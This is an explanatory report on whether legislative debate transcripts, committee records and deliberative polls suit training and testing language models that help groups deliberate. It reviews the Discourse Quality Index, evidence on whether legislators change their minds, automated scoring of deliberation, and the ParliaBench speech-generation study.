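# Training and evaluating AI deliberation using legislative debate records

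## The records and the three uses proposed for them

Legislatures publish most of what their members say in public session, along with committee proceedings, amendments and votes. These records, which often span many decades, show how people argue about public decisions. In recent years researchers have begun using them to train and test large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One hope is that the records could help build models that support deliberation, meaning discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before a collective decision, and may change their minds. A smaller body of evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same survey before and after discussing an issue. Whether either source suits this purpose depends a good deal on what it contains and what the model is meant to do.

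Groups want help because discussion gets harder as more people join. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual problems of online consultations: posts pile up, many repeat each other, participants add ideas without reading anyone else's, and officials struggle to evaluate the result. Good moderators help, but there are never enough of them. Forums that manage serious discussion stay small. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 people, and even a well-funded deliberative poll has only a few hundred. An ordinary opinion poll reaches more people, but it covers only a few judgments and leaves no room to discuss them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI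 mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes. Enríquez and colleagues think software can ease this trade-off between size and discussion, because each extra participant would require computing time rather than staff time. They also concede that LLM-written summaries often underrepresent minority views.

### Plenary transcripts

The speakers in a plenary, a sitting of the whole chamber, are members of the legislature, including ministers. Each contribution by one speaker is called an intervention. The British record, Hansard, has a typical format. It attributes every intervention to a named member and lists how members voted. UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* describes the text as "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Readers can see a speech within about three hours and the full daily record the next morning.

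Hansard is edited, but Erskine May, the guide to parliamentary procedure, says the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech", a standard definition quoted in *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025). Hansard's editor, Jack Homer, explained the practice to the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) inquiry. If a member says that a constituent turns 100 tomorrow, but the birthday is the day after, staff will quietly fix it. If a member makes a small slip in a question and a minister answers on those terms, the slip stays, because changing it would make nonsense of the reply. This rule is useful for studying argument because it preserves the link between one intervention and the next. Some remarks are still removed. Feldman cites a Speaker's announcement in January 2008 that two "sedentary remarks", which members had made from their seats,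 would come out of the permanent record.

Hansard also carries text that nobody spoke, such as written ministerial statements, and LLMs may now be writing some of it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020 and on imitations of them by two LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. On newer documents, the classifier flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of British written statements from the first four months of 2026, against 2.4% in 2021, when any flag was almost certainly a false alarm. When applied to whole documents, which produces far fewer false alarms, it flagged 2.1% of the British statements from 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish parliamentary motions from the 2025–26 session. None of the documents disclosed any use of an LLM. The study did not cover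 speeches, so it gives no rate for debates. Still, a model trained on recent written records will be trained partly on the output of other models.

Nobody surveys members before or after a plenary debate. The closest measure of their opinions is a single vote at the end, which covers only the motion being debated.

### Committee records

In Britain, bill committees go through proposed laws, and select committees question ministers, officials and outside witnesses. Hansard staff transcribe both. The transcript of the Procedure Committee's session with Homer is a representative example. It lists the members present and the two witnesses, numbers the questions from 56 to 78, and gives each answer under the speaker's name. Select committees settle the wording of their reports in private, so there is no transcript of members bargaining over the text.

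Editors tend to change committee transcripts less than chamber speeches. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors should produce an accurate and readable record of chamber speeches but mostly keep committee witnesses' exact words, even where these are confusing or ungrammatical.

Local bodies often have no official reporter, only a video. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned public Zoom recordings into transcripts of an appeal court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, 1.72 million words in all. Speech-recognition software usually labels people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the labels do not carry over from one meeting to the next. Merrill and Srivastava instead identified speakers by reading the name on whichever video tile Zoom had highlighted. In a check, paid annotators matched 98.5% of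 utterances to the right speaker. The meetings are similar to the small ones that a deliberation tool would serve, but these records too lack a survey of what the participants thought before and after.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organisers first poll a random, representative sample on an issue. They then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and work out questions for competing experts and political leaders. At the end, they answer the same survey again. Stanford counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

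Many of these events now take place by video. Stanford University's *Online Deliberation Platform* replaces the human moderator with an automated one that runs a speaking queue and a timed agenda. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes three events that used the platform. Participants met in rooms of typically 5 to 12 people, spoke in turns of up to 45 seconds, and answered survey questions on a scale from 0 to 10 with a "no opinion" option. Two of the events also had a control group, which answered both surveys but saw no briefing and joined no discussion. People's answers drift when they take the same survey twice, so a control group is needed to distinguish that drift from the effect of deliberating.

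The speakers are ordinary citizens, the main product is two sets of numerical answers, and no official editor prepares a report of what they said. Researchers can also study the discussions where transcripts exist, but it is hard to get both a control group and transcripts that can be linked to the survey answers. Meta sponsored two events with control groups, in 2022 and 2023, but their transcripts did not match the survey questions cleanly. The third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues were able to link the talk in 116 small groups to opinion change on eight questions.

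### How much text there is

ParlaMint is the largest ready-made collection of parliamentary debates covering many countries. Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released version 5.0 in July 2025. It contains 8,073,406 utterances, about 1.23 billion words, from 29 European countries and autonomous regions, mostly dating from 2015 to the middle of 2022. Each speech comes with the speaker's name, role and party, and a topic assigned by software. The files also record whether each party was in government or opposition and its position on the left-right spectrum, and they mark interruptions and applause. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) built a further dataset on version 5.0.

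*The Hansard Corpus, 1802-2023* (Brezina, 2024) covers Britain alone and contains 2 billion words. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) merges 22 sources in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish, including some party manifestos. Its 44.98 million documents run from 1803 to 2026 and contain about 17.2 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Much of the older text comes from scanned pages. Bhatia and colleagues discarded about 8% of the oldest pages in the German records of 1867 to 1942 because the scanning software had read them too poorly.

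Collecting more debate records would not supply a kind of information that the records lack. Even another billion words of Hansard would not show whether a member who spoke against a bill found anything persuasive in the other side's case.

### Three tasks, and a committee of ten

"Helping a group deliberate" covers at least three jobs. In an invented example that shows the differences, a ten-member committee is debating a charge on cars that enter the city centre. Seven members favour it because they want cleaner air. Two oppose it because of what it would cost low-paid shift workers. The last objects on privacy grounds to the number-plate cameras that would enforce it.

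One job for a model is to help the ten people while they talk. It might prompt the two opponents to say how many shift workers drive in, or point out that nobody has replied to the objection about cameras. It might also help soften the tone. Behrendt and colleagues describe an experiment in which an assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested gentler wordings to pairs of people arguing about gun control. Testing whether such help does any good requires comparing discussions with and without it.

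Summarising the disagreement is different because the model reports what has already happened. A summary such as "Most members supported the charge, though some raised concerns" would be true but nearly useless, because it merges an objection about wages with one about surveillance, and these call for quite different remedies. A vote count has the same defect. If the tenth member votes against, the record shows seven to three but doesn't show that the three disagree among themselves. Evaluators can check a summary against the transcript to see whether it includes each position, with its reasons, in fair proportion.

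Another proposed use is writing a group statement, a text meant to express what the members can jointly accept. Suppose a draft proposes the charge, a discount for low-paid night workers, and the deletion of camera images within a day. All ten members might accept it, but nobody may have proposed it during the debate, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it is a good statement. Only the members can settle that, by saying whether they accept it. The best-known system of this type is the Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024), which acts as a mediator, the person or model that writes a statement on a group's behalf from its members' opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts it with Polis, a platform that collects participants' votes and groups people by how they voted, so that the pattern of disagreement stays visible. Polis is closer to the summarising use, although both systems are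 often described as finding consensus.

### From record to model

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the text that actually came next becomes more probable. For example, a model trained on enough of Hansard should assign a high probability to "move" after "I beg to".

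Fine-tuning continues this process on a chosen set of examples. In Merrill and Srivastava's method, each example from a meeting contains up to 1,024 tokens of discussion, with speakers' names, followed by what one particular participant said next. After training on enough of these, the model produces remarks in that person's manner. Fine-tuning also passes on any imbalance in the source. The British dataset in *ParliaBench* (2025), a project on generating parliamentary speeches, has 447,778 speeches, 59% of them by Conservatives. A model trained on it learns mostly from Conservative speeches, simply because Conservatives spoke the most between 2015 and 2022.

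A reward model predicts how much a person would approve of a given text. Researchers collect people's ratings of many texts and train the model to reproduce them. It can then score new drafts far faster than people could. For the committee of ten, a good reward model would take a member's stated opinion and a draft statement and estimate how that member would rate the draft. Parliamentary records look weakest as training data for this use, because they contain many opinions and a fair number of drafts, in the form of bills and amendments, but no ratings. Votes are a crude substitute, since a member may vote for a text they dislike because their party requires it.

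A model can also be given documents at the time of use, without further training. Software searches an archive for relevant passages and supplies them to the model with the user's question. Parlex, a tool for British civil servants, uses parliamentary records in this way. It combines search with AI-assisted analysis of parliamentary discussions, according to *Parlex*, a description from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In 2025, a parliamentary question asked what data the government had used to train Parlex to forecast parliamentary reactions. The minister Ian Murray replied that it was not a newly trained model (Parallel Parliament, *Government*, 2025). It searches Hansard, written questions and select committee material. The practical advantage is that an official can look up the passage and check whether the model has described it correctly.

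The uses described so far draw on the record to help produce an answer, while testing uses it to judge one. For example, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines whether LLM summaries of 1,242 interventions from 50 European Parliament debates represent the speakers fairly. It uses debates from 2005 and 2006 because it needed official translations of the transcripts, which the Parliament later stopped publishing. Because the debates are old and public, the model may have seen them during its original training, which would weaken the test. Test material also loses much of its value once developers start training on it. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use four American deliberative polls, covering 65 policy proposals in total, as a standard for judging how conversations with LLMs change people's views. They say explicitly that developers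 should not optimise for the benchmark. A chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means, and a developer who trained it to match the polls' results would no longer learn much from a match.

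## Whether legislative debate is deliberation

People often call parliaments deliberative bodies, and much of the case for training or testing models on their records depends on whether they are. If deliberation means giving and weighing reasons before a collective decision, people are not deliberating when they trade opinions without reasons, when nobody considers the reasons they give, or when the group has already decided. Behrendt and colleagues list four dimensions of deliberation: rationality, civility, interactivity and equality. These are best read as measures of how well a group deliberates, since a bad-tempered discussion can still be deliberation, even if it is a poor example.

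Landwehr and Holzinger (2010), in *Institutional determinants of deliberative interaction*, distinguish deliberation from similar activities by asking whether people talk publicly and in dialogue, so that a listener can challenge a speaker, and whether they are under pressure to reach a joint decision. Deliberation has both features, whereas debate before an audience has neither, because speakers present opposing cases in turn and nobody expects them to agree by the end. In bargaining, the parties are under pressure to agree, but they rely on demands, promises and threats rather than on reasons anyone could share.

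The ten-member committee considering a charge on cars could do any of these. If one opponent hears new figures on asthma and starts to wonder whether a discount for shift workers would meet her concern, she is deliberating. If she offers her vote in return for a bus shelter in her ward, she is bargaining. If she reads out a prepared attack on the charge for the local press, she is debating. And if her party chose its line the night before, she may just be explaining to voters a decision she can no longer change, though her words could be almost the same as when she was deliberating.

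### The argument for using the records

Researchers sometimes take for granted that parliamentary debate is deliberation. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, describe legislative debates as deliberation by elites. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, the transcripts of third-reading debates on three Canadian bills and asked it for policy recommendations, three conservative and three liberal. They then checked that each recommendation traced back to something a member had said. That is a sensible check on the model, but it doesn't show whether any member weighed what the others said. Third reading is also a late stage to look for deliberation, since the chamber has largely settled the text and is about to vote on it.

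Spelled out, the argument for treating the records as deliberation runs roughly as follows:

1. Members give reasons for what they propose.
2. They respond to one another's reasons.
3. The exchange can change their positions.
4. The record shows when it does.
5. The members stand for the people whom the decision affects.
6. Therefore, the record is a record of deliberation on behalf of those people, and a model can learn from it or be tested on it as such.

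The evidence for these premises is very uneven. Much of it comes from a single measuring instrument, which needs some explanation.

### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people discover which norms are valid by giving and criticising reasons. A coder divides a debate into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. The coder then ignores everything except demands (proposals about what should or should not be decided) and the case made for them, which excludes clarifying questions, and codes each remaining speech on seven items.

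In an invented speech, one of the two members who oppose the car charge on behalf of shift workers says, "The charge starts at five in the morning. No bus leaves the eastern estates before six, so the cleaners who keep our hospital open would have to drive in and pay it out of some of the lowest wages in the city. I accept my colleague's point about children's lungs, and I could live with the charge if it started at seven."

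| Item | Possible codes | Code for this speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off; 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification; 3: at least two | 2, because the missing bus links the starting time to the cost for cleaners |
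| Content of justification | 0: the interests of a group; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged (0, 2a and 2b can apply together) | 0 and 2b |
| Respect for the groups to be helped | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks either way; 2: at least one positive remark | 2, for "who keep our hospital open" |
| Respect for others' demands | The same three codes; not coded if the only demand is one the speaker supports | 1, because she says nothing good or bad about the charge itself |
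| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values at least one | 3, for "I accept" |
| Constructive politics | 0: no compromise; 1: a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: a compromise on the present agenda | 2 |

Another coder could reasonably disagree. The remark about low wages might count as a second complete justification, which would raise that item to 3.

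Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues from February 1998. Two of them separately coded its 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. This is impressive, but the coders had helped design the index, and some judgements were easy because no speaker complained of an interruption, all mentioned the interests of some group, and none offered a compromise. Leaving out those three questions reduces agreement to about 87%.

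Researchers can add up the codes only for items that tend to rise and fall together. In the Commons debate, these were the level of justification, appeals to the common good, and respect for groups. The average speech scored 3.98 out of 6, and the invented speech about cleaners would score 5. But this total mostly measures how well a member presents a case. It leaves out the speaker's concession about children's lungs and her offer to compromise, which are the best signs that she is deliberating.

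The index also has no established thresholds for high and low quality. Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that empirical research has not produced any, so they compare other discussions with a best-practice case instead.

### Reasons and replies

The claim that members give reasons is fairly well supported. In the 1998 debate, some speeches contained no justification, but others contained several. Beverley Hughes, a Labour member, gave three complete reasons for extending family-friendly employment policies to fathers.

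Landwehr and Holzinger analyzed a debate in the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 30 January 2002 about importing embryonic stem cells for research. They divided the transcript into speech acts, each usually about a sentence long, and classified 76% of them as arguing and only 2% as bargaining. But "arguing" is a broad category. Almost half of the arguing speech acts were bare assertions, and another fifth presented something as already established. They counted 64 justifications in a little over three hours of debate, compared with 132 in an excerpt of similar length from a citizen conference on the same subject.

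The evidence that members respond to one another is much weaker. Only 16% of the arguing in the Bundestag was dialogical, meaning that it took the form of questions, contradictions, concessions and the like, compared with 56% among the citizens. The citizens asked 67 questions, and the members of parliament asked none. This is unsurprising because the Bundestag had fixed its list of speakers in advance, and members brought prepared texts and had strict time limits.

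Commons procedure leaves more room for replies because a member can give way to a colleague mid-speech. Even so, the two DQI coders agreed that there was a counterargument to respond to in only five of the 56 speeches in the 1998 debate. In one exchange, the Conservative Robert Syms suggested that the position of women had improved over the previous 20 years, and Labour's Jane Griffiths answered that there was no reason for complacency. As Steenbergen and colleagues observe, her answer doesn't address his claim. A model trained to predict the next intervention would learn from many exchanges like this one.

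### Changing position, and leaving a trace

The stem cell debate should have been a good opportunity for members to change their minds, because their parties had let them vote according to conscience and the outcome was open. Before the debate, 460 of the members who voted had signed one of three motions: a ban on imports, permission for them, or a compromise. Only one of the 460 voted for a different motion in the first ballot. He returned to his original choice in the second, and Landwehr and Holzinger suggest that he may have ticked the wrong box.

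The debate may have had more effect on the 138 members who had signed nothing. Of these, 45% voted for the compromise, compared with 35% of the signatories. But people undecided on an unfamiliar subject may prefer a middle option anyway. Landwehr and Holzinger sent questionnaires to these members nearly four years later and received 26 replies. One member reported moving from supporting a ban to supporting the compromise.

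Views changed more at the citizen conference. After hearing from experts, about half the participants said they had become more sceptical. Their ranking of the relevant considerations also shifted over three weekends, while a control group's stayed stable. I would not draw strong conclusions from the direction of the change, because the participants had chosen mostly critical experts.

Legislators sometimes change their positions in response to others' objections. *Deliberative Politics in Action* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2004) opens with the case of René Rhinow, a German-speaking member of the Swiss Council of States. Rhinow had proposed in committee that the constitution should guarantee freedom of language. After many French speakers objected, he withdrew the proposal in the plenary session, citing the importance of peace among the language groups. Building a training set would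 require finding many such cases.

Changes of mind are hard to find in a transcript, because it rarely includes what a member thought beforehand. Rhinow is an exception, since his proposal, its withdrawal and his explanation were all public. For the Bundestag, Landwehr and Holzinger needed the signatures on the motions, a roll-call vote and a survey just to establish that members' positions had changed little. Members from different parties had drafted the compromise motion over the preceding autumn and winter, and they later turned it into a bill at informal meetings. Most members had made up their minds before the plenary debate that the transcript records.

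A recorded change of position may also be insincere. Habermas's theory requires speakers to mean what they say, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the DQI because a coder cannot observe it. *Deliberation in parliaments*, a critical review of this research, argues that the index could therefore score a hypocrite highly for using the right phrases about respect and the common good. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, accept that no available test cleanly separates deliberation from strategic rhetoric. They think this matters less than critics suppose, because we should expect a good politician to combine the two. That seems a fair defence of politicians, but it doesn't help a developer who wants examples labelled "persuaded" and "not persuaded".

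### Open and closed sittings

These criticisms might apply to the Bundestag and the Commons but not to legislatures in general. Steiner and colleagues compared plenary debates and committee meetings in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Switzerland has a consensus system, in which the main parties govern together and minorities have strong vetoes. Britain is the standard example of a majoritarian system, in which the winning party forms the government and the opposition attacks it.

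*The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005), a later summary of the project, reports better deliberation in consensus systems, presidential systems and second chambers. Deliberation was also better in sittings closed to the public and on issues that divided members less. On this account, committees do well insofar as they meet in private, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same advantage from a televised hearing.

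The improvement was mainly in respect. According to *Deliberation in parliaments*, the three respect items were the only ones in the DQI that changed consistently as Steiner and colleagues had predicted. Members often scored well for respect but very low for constructive politics, meaning they treated their opponents' arguments courteously but kept their own positions. As Bächtiger and Beste summarise the research, members justify their positions more fully in public sittings but show more respect in private ones. The debates closest to the ideal took place in closed sittings of a second chamber, in a consensus system with weak party discipline, on an issue that was not very polarised. Bächtiger and Beste acknowledge that this combination is rare.

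Open and closed sittings can be hard to compare because they may deal with different business. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), avoids this problem by comparing meetings of the same body, under the same chairman, before and after its members knew they were speaking for the record. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In 1993 members learned that transcripts had survived, and the committee agreed to publish them after a delay of five years.

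Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to measure what each member talked about, and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After the change, the newer members seemed to prepare more thoroughly, covering more topics and citing more figures when discussing the economy. But once the committee turned to the interest-rate decision, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the chairman's themes. The estimates suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. Central bankers have no constituents to please, so the detailed results may not apply to legislators, but parliaments show a similar pattern of better-prepared contributions and less exchange.

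Collecting data on deliberation is difficult because the sittings that seem most deliberative often have no public transcript, and publishing transcripts in future would probably change how members speak.

### Whom the members speak for

Elected members have a stronger claim to speak for the people affected than any random group of volunteers, because voters chose them and can remove them. Bächtiger and Beste argue that representatives should defend their constituents' interests when these conflict with other people's. On this view, a member who refuses to change position may be doing the job properly. Bächtiger and Beste also quote the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who worries that each of the arrangements that improve discussion makes representatives less accountable. When parties govern together or meet in private, members are more willing to listen, but voters find it harder to know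 whom to blame.

Representation also affects how much text each side produces. In the stem cell debate, the Bundestag allotted speaking time according to the number of members who had signed each motion. This rule is defensible for a parliament, but it leaves the transcript with fewer arguments for the less popular options, whatever their merits.

Citizen events have problems too. The organisers of the German conference wrote to 14,000 people. About 400 replied, 17 attended the first weekend, and five of those dropped out, including the only participant with little formal education. The people with most at stake may not get to speak in either setting. For instance, the cleaners in the invented example depend on a councillor to mention them.

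### Committee and council transcripts

Committee hearings partly make up for this because they bring in outsiders. In the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, these include civil servants, legal advisers, academic experts, local mayors and bereaved parents. The Ivrit.ai project has published more than 30,000 Knesset committee protocols from November 2018 to January 2026, along with over 15,000 hours of recordings. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) samples 100 of these meetings, all about bills.

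An average meeting in the sample had 17 speakers and 365 turns, with a median turn of ten words, so the transcripts look very different from a series of plenary speeches. Speakers often interrupt each other and bargain over deadlines, and they sometimes solve practical problems. The chair can dominate, as in a session on broadcasting where one person spoke 60.5% of the words. At the other extreme, none of the 24 speakers in a discussion of disposable shopping bags spoke more than 15.8%.

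Merrill and Srivastava's Zoom transcripts cover smaller bodies. Together with the Knesset protocols, they are much better evidence of how people respond to one another in a working meeting than plenary speeches are. They would also be a more natural source of training examples for a facilitator's work, such as bringing a speaker back to the question. They would not be for a mediator's work, because they too lack ratings of draft statements.

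The DQI does not fit such meetings well, because it was designed for speeches that make demands and a hearing consists largely of questions. A coder who follows the original rules would discard a member's request for a figure from a ministry, even if the answer changed the committee's mind.

### How well models score deliberation

Coding debates by hand is slow, so several groups now use LLMs. Shizgal and colleagues had six models apply the DQI to their 100 Knesset meetings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Agreement among the models was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.40 across DQI items, but it was 0.08 on the level of justification, so the models barely agreed on which meetings contained better reasoning.

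Two human coders did much better on that item in the 1998 Commons debate, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.615. The comparison is rough, partly because the people coded one speech at a time, while the models gave a single code to a passage of up to 1,500 words. In these committees, such a passage contains about 50 turns on average, and Shizgal and colleagues then averaged the codes over each meeting. It isn't obvious how to code a passage in which one person gives two excellent reasons and six others give none.

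Agreement rose to between 0.57 and 0.58 when the models used criteria that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written after reading ten other Knesset transcripts. But the most reliable of these criteria concerned decorum, with an alpha of up to 0.83. Models seem to agree far more on whether people behaved well than on whether they argued well. A developer who used such scores as a training target might make a model more polite without improving its arguments.

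Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The study compared a model's judgments with people's only once, on a simpler task. GPT-6-luna, a model from September 2026, judged whether exchanges of three turns were good or bad deliberation, and it matched the human verdict in 82% of 50 test cases. Shizgal and colleagues had already discarded the exchanges on which their human annotators disagreed, so the test left out the hardest cases.

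Scoring shorter texts may work better. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to score online chat one message at a time with an adapted DQI. Checks against human judgements of 108 messages, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro, indicated high consistency. A single message is close to the unit that Steenbergen and colleagues designed the index to score.

Even an accurate score might reveal little about whether anyone weighed the arguments. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes 1,320 sessions in which groups of LLMs discussed an issue. The LLMs averaged 2.939 on AQuA, an automated measure of deliberative quality. Human participants in Europolis, a deliberative poll held across the European Union, averaged 2.980, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The LLMs gave reasons, showed respect and were almost never sarcastic.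 Their scores also varied far less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the humans. If current LLMs can already produce text with these qualities, fine-tuning them on parliamentary speeches to get more of it would achieve very little.

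## Models trained on parliamentary speech

Several teams have trained models on parliamentary speech. Most trained a model to talk like a member of parliament, while one trained a model to label what members say. Neither ability amounts to helping a group reason together, though labelling is closer to it.

### What a model learns from continuing speeches

When developers fine-tune a model to continue speeches, its error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The error is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Researchers often report the exponential of the average error, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token.

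This calculation does not depend on the quality of the speech. Suppose that, in the committee discussing the car charge, the member worried about privacy asks how long the council would keep the camera images. The next speaker ignores the question and praises the charge's effect on air quality. A model that predicted the praise has a lower error than one that predicted an answer. A good chair would have pointed out that the question was still open, but nobody did, so training makes the model less likely to make that remark.

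A model trained on parliamentary speech can still learn to reply well from speakers who do. How much it learns depends on the record and on how the developers divide it into training examples.

### ParliaBench

*ParliaBench* is the most thorough attempt to train models to write parliamentary speeches and to score the results. A team at the National Technical University of Athens released it in 2025 and published it at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. The data come from the British part of ParlaMint and cover both Houses from January 2015 to July 2022, with 1,901 speakers and almost 100 million words. Each speech has labels for party, position on the left-right spectrum, House, debate title and one of 21 topics. If a speech answers a question, the data also include the question.

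*ParliaBench* includes only affiliations with at least 1,000 speeches, which reduced their number from 28 to 11. The Greens qualified with 1,992 speeches by three people. *ParliaBench* also excludes points of order and anything under 35 words. This is sensible for training a model to make speeches, but members often use short interventions to question or correct one another.

The team fine-tuned five small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen2 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers.) To save memory, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original model, leaves it fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters alongside it. They then asked all ten versions, original and fine-tuned, for 3,000 speeches each. Automatic checks rejected speeches with faults such as stray formatting, endless repetition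 or a refusal to answer, and a model had up to three attempts at each speech. The team kept only the prompts for which all ten versions succeeded and had complete scores, which left 27,560 speeches, or 2,756 from each version.

About 90% of the prompts gave the labels and a generic instruction, such as "Address the debate on Food Waste on AGRI-FOODSTUFFS". The rest contained a question asked in Parliament. The training data had the same structure, so in most cases the models learned to make a speech without seeing what anyone else had said. For example, when asked for a Conservative speech on the courts service, the fine-tuned Gemma began "The hon. Gentleman is absolutely right to say", although the prompt contained no earlier speech.

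### Political Spectrum Alignment and Party Alignment

*ParliaBench* uses 14 measures, including two new ones meant to show whether a speech suits the party it was written for. Both new measures rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The average of the embeddings of all a party's real speeches, called a centroid, represents that party's typical speech. Party Alignment is the cosine similarity between a generated speech's embedding and the centroid of the requested party. It is near 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

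Political Spectrum Alignment (PSA) uses centroids for political positions, from far left (−6) to far right (+6). It finds the position whose centroid is most similar to the speech, and then reduces that similarity if the position is the wrong one:

PSA = similarity × (1 − distance ÷ 12)

The distance is the number of steps between the position found and the position requested. If the steps are evenly spaced, Labour's centre-left is at −2 and the Conservatives' centre-right is at +2. A speech requested for Labour but closest to the centre-right, with a similarity of 0.6, would score 0.6 × (1 − 4 ÷ 12), or 0.4. Matching the other party's position therefore lowers the score by only a third, and a speech with a similarity of 0.9 to the centre-right would score the same as one with a similarity of 0.6 to the centre-left.

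Embeddings also reflect a speech's topic. This may be why the fine-tuned models' Party Alignment averaged 0.610 on economics, which members often discuss, but 0.516 on science.

### What fine-tuning changed

The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning. Flow-Judge, an LLM with 3.8 billion parameters, scored authenticity and overall quality out of 10. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's speeches repeat one another's phrases, so a lower score means more variety.

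| Model | PSA | Party Alignment | Authenticity | Overall quality | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 4.4 → 6.1 | 4.8 → 5.4 | 0.006 → 0.018 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 3.8 → 4.2 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 4.2 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 3.7 | 0.008 → 0.016 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 6.6 → 5.7 | 6.3 → 5.0 | 0.020 → 0.017 |
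| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.34 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.58 | 3.0 → 6.1 | 3.1 → 5.4 | 0.006 → 0.016 |

Fine-tuning produced statistically significant improvements in 45 of 70 comparisons (five models on 14 measures). PSA rose for every model, and Party Alignment rose for all but Mistral. Yi improved the most, partly because it started so low. One of the speeches it generated before fine-tuning ended with the words "Speech generated by AI assistant." The original models seem not to have been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the task was.

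The judge's marks are hard to trust. The original Qwen, with no parliamentary fine-tuning, got the highest average of the ten versions for both authenticity and overall quality. Yet its top-scoring speech begins with a note that it is an example of how to write this type of speech. The team did not ask people to check any of the marks.

Self-BLEU rose for four of the five models, and roughly doubled or tripled for three. The project's website says that Self-BLEU fell, but it fell only for Qwen. The version of *ParliaBench* published at LREC describes a trade-off between political authenticity and lexical diversity. The loss of diversity is small on a scale that runs to 1, and a model can repeat phrases while giving different reasons. Still, the loss is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to bring out unusual arguments, such as the lone objection to the cameras.

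These scores are close to worthless as evidence about deliberation. The team say they assessed neither the structure of the arguments nor the accuracy of the facts. One sample from the fine-tuned Mistral gives 2018 as the 70th anniversary of both the atomic bombing of Japan and the founding of NATO, which took place in 1945 and 1949. The judge's relevance score, which measures whether a speech addresses its prompt, is the closest thing to a test of responsiveness. It rose for three models but fell for Gemma and Qwen, and most prompts contained no question to respond to.

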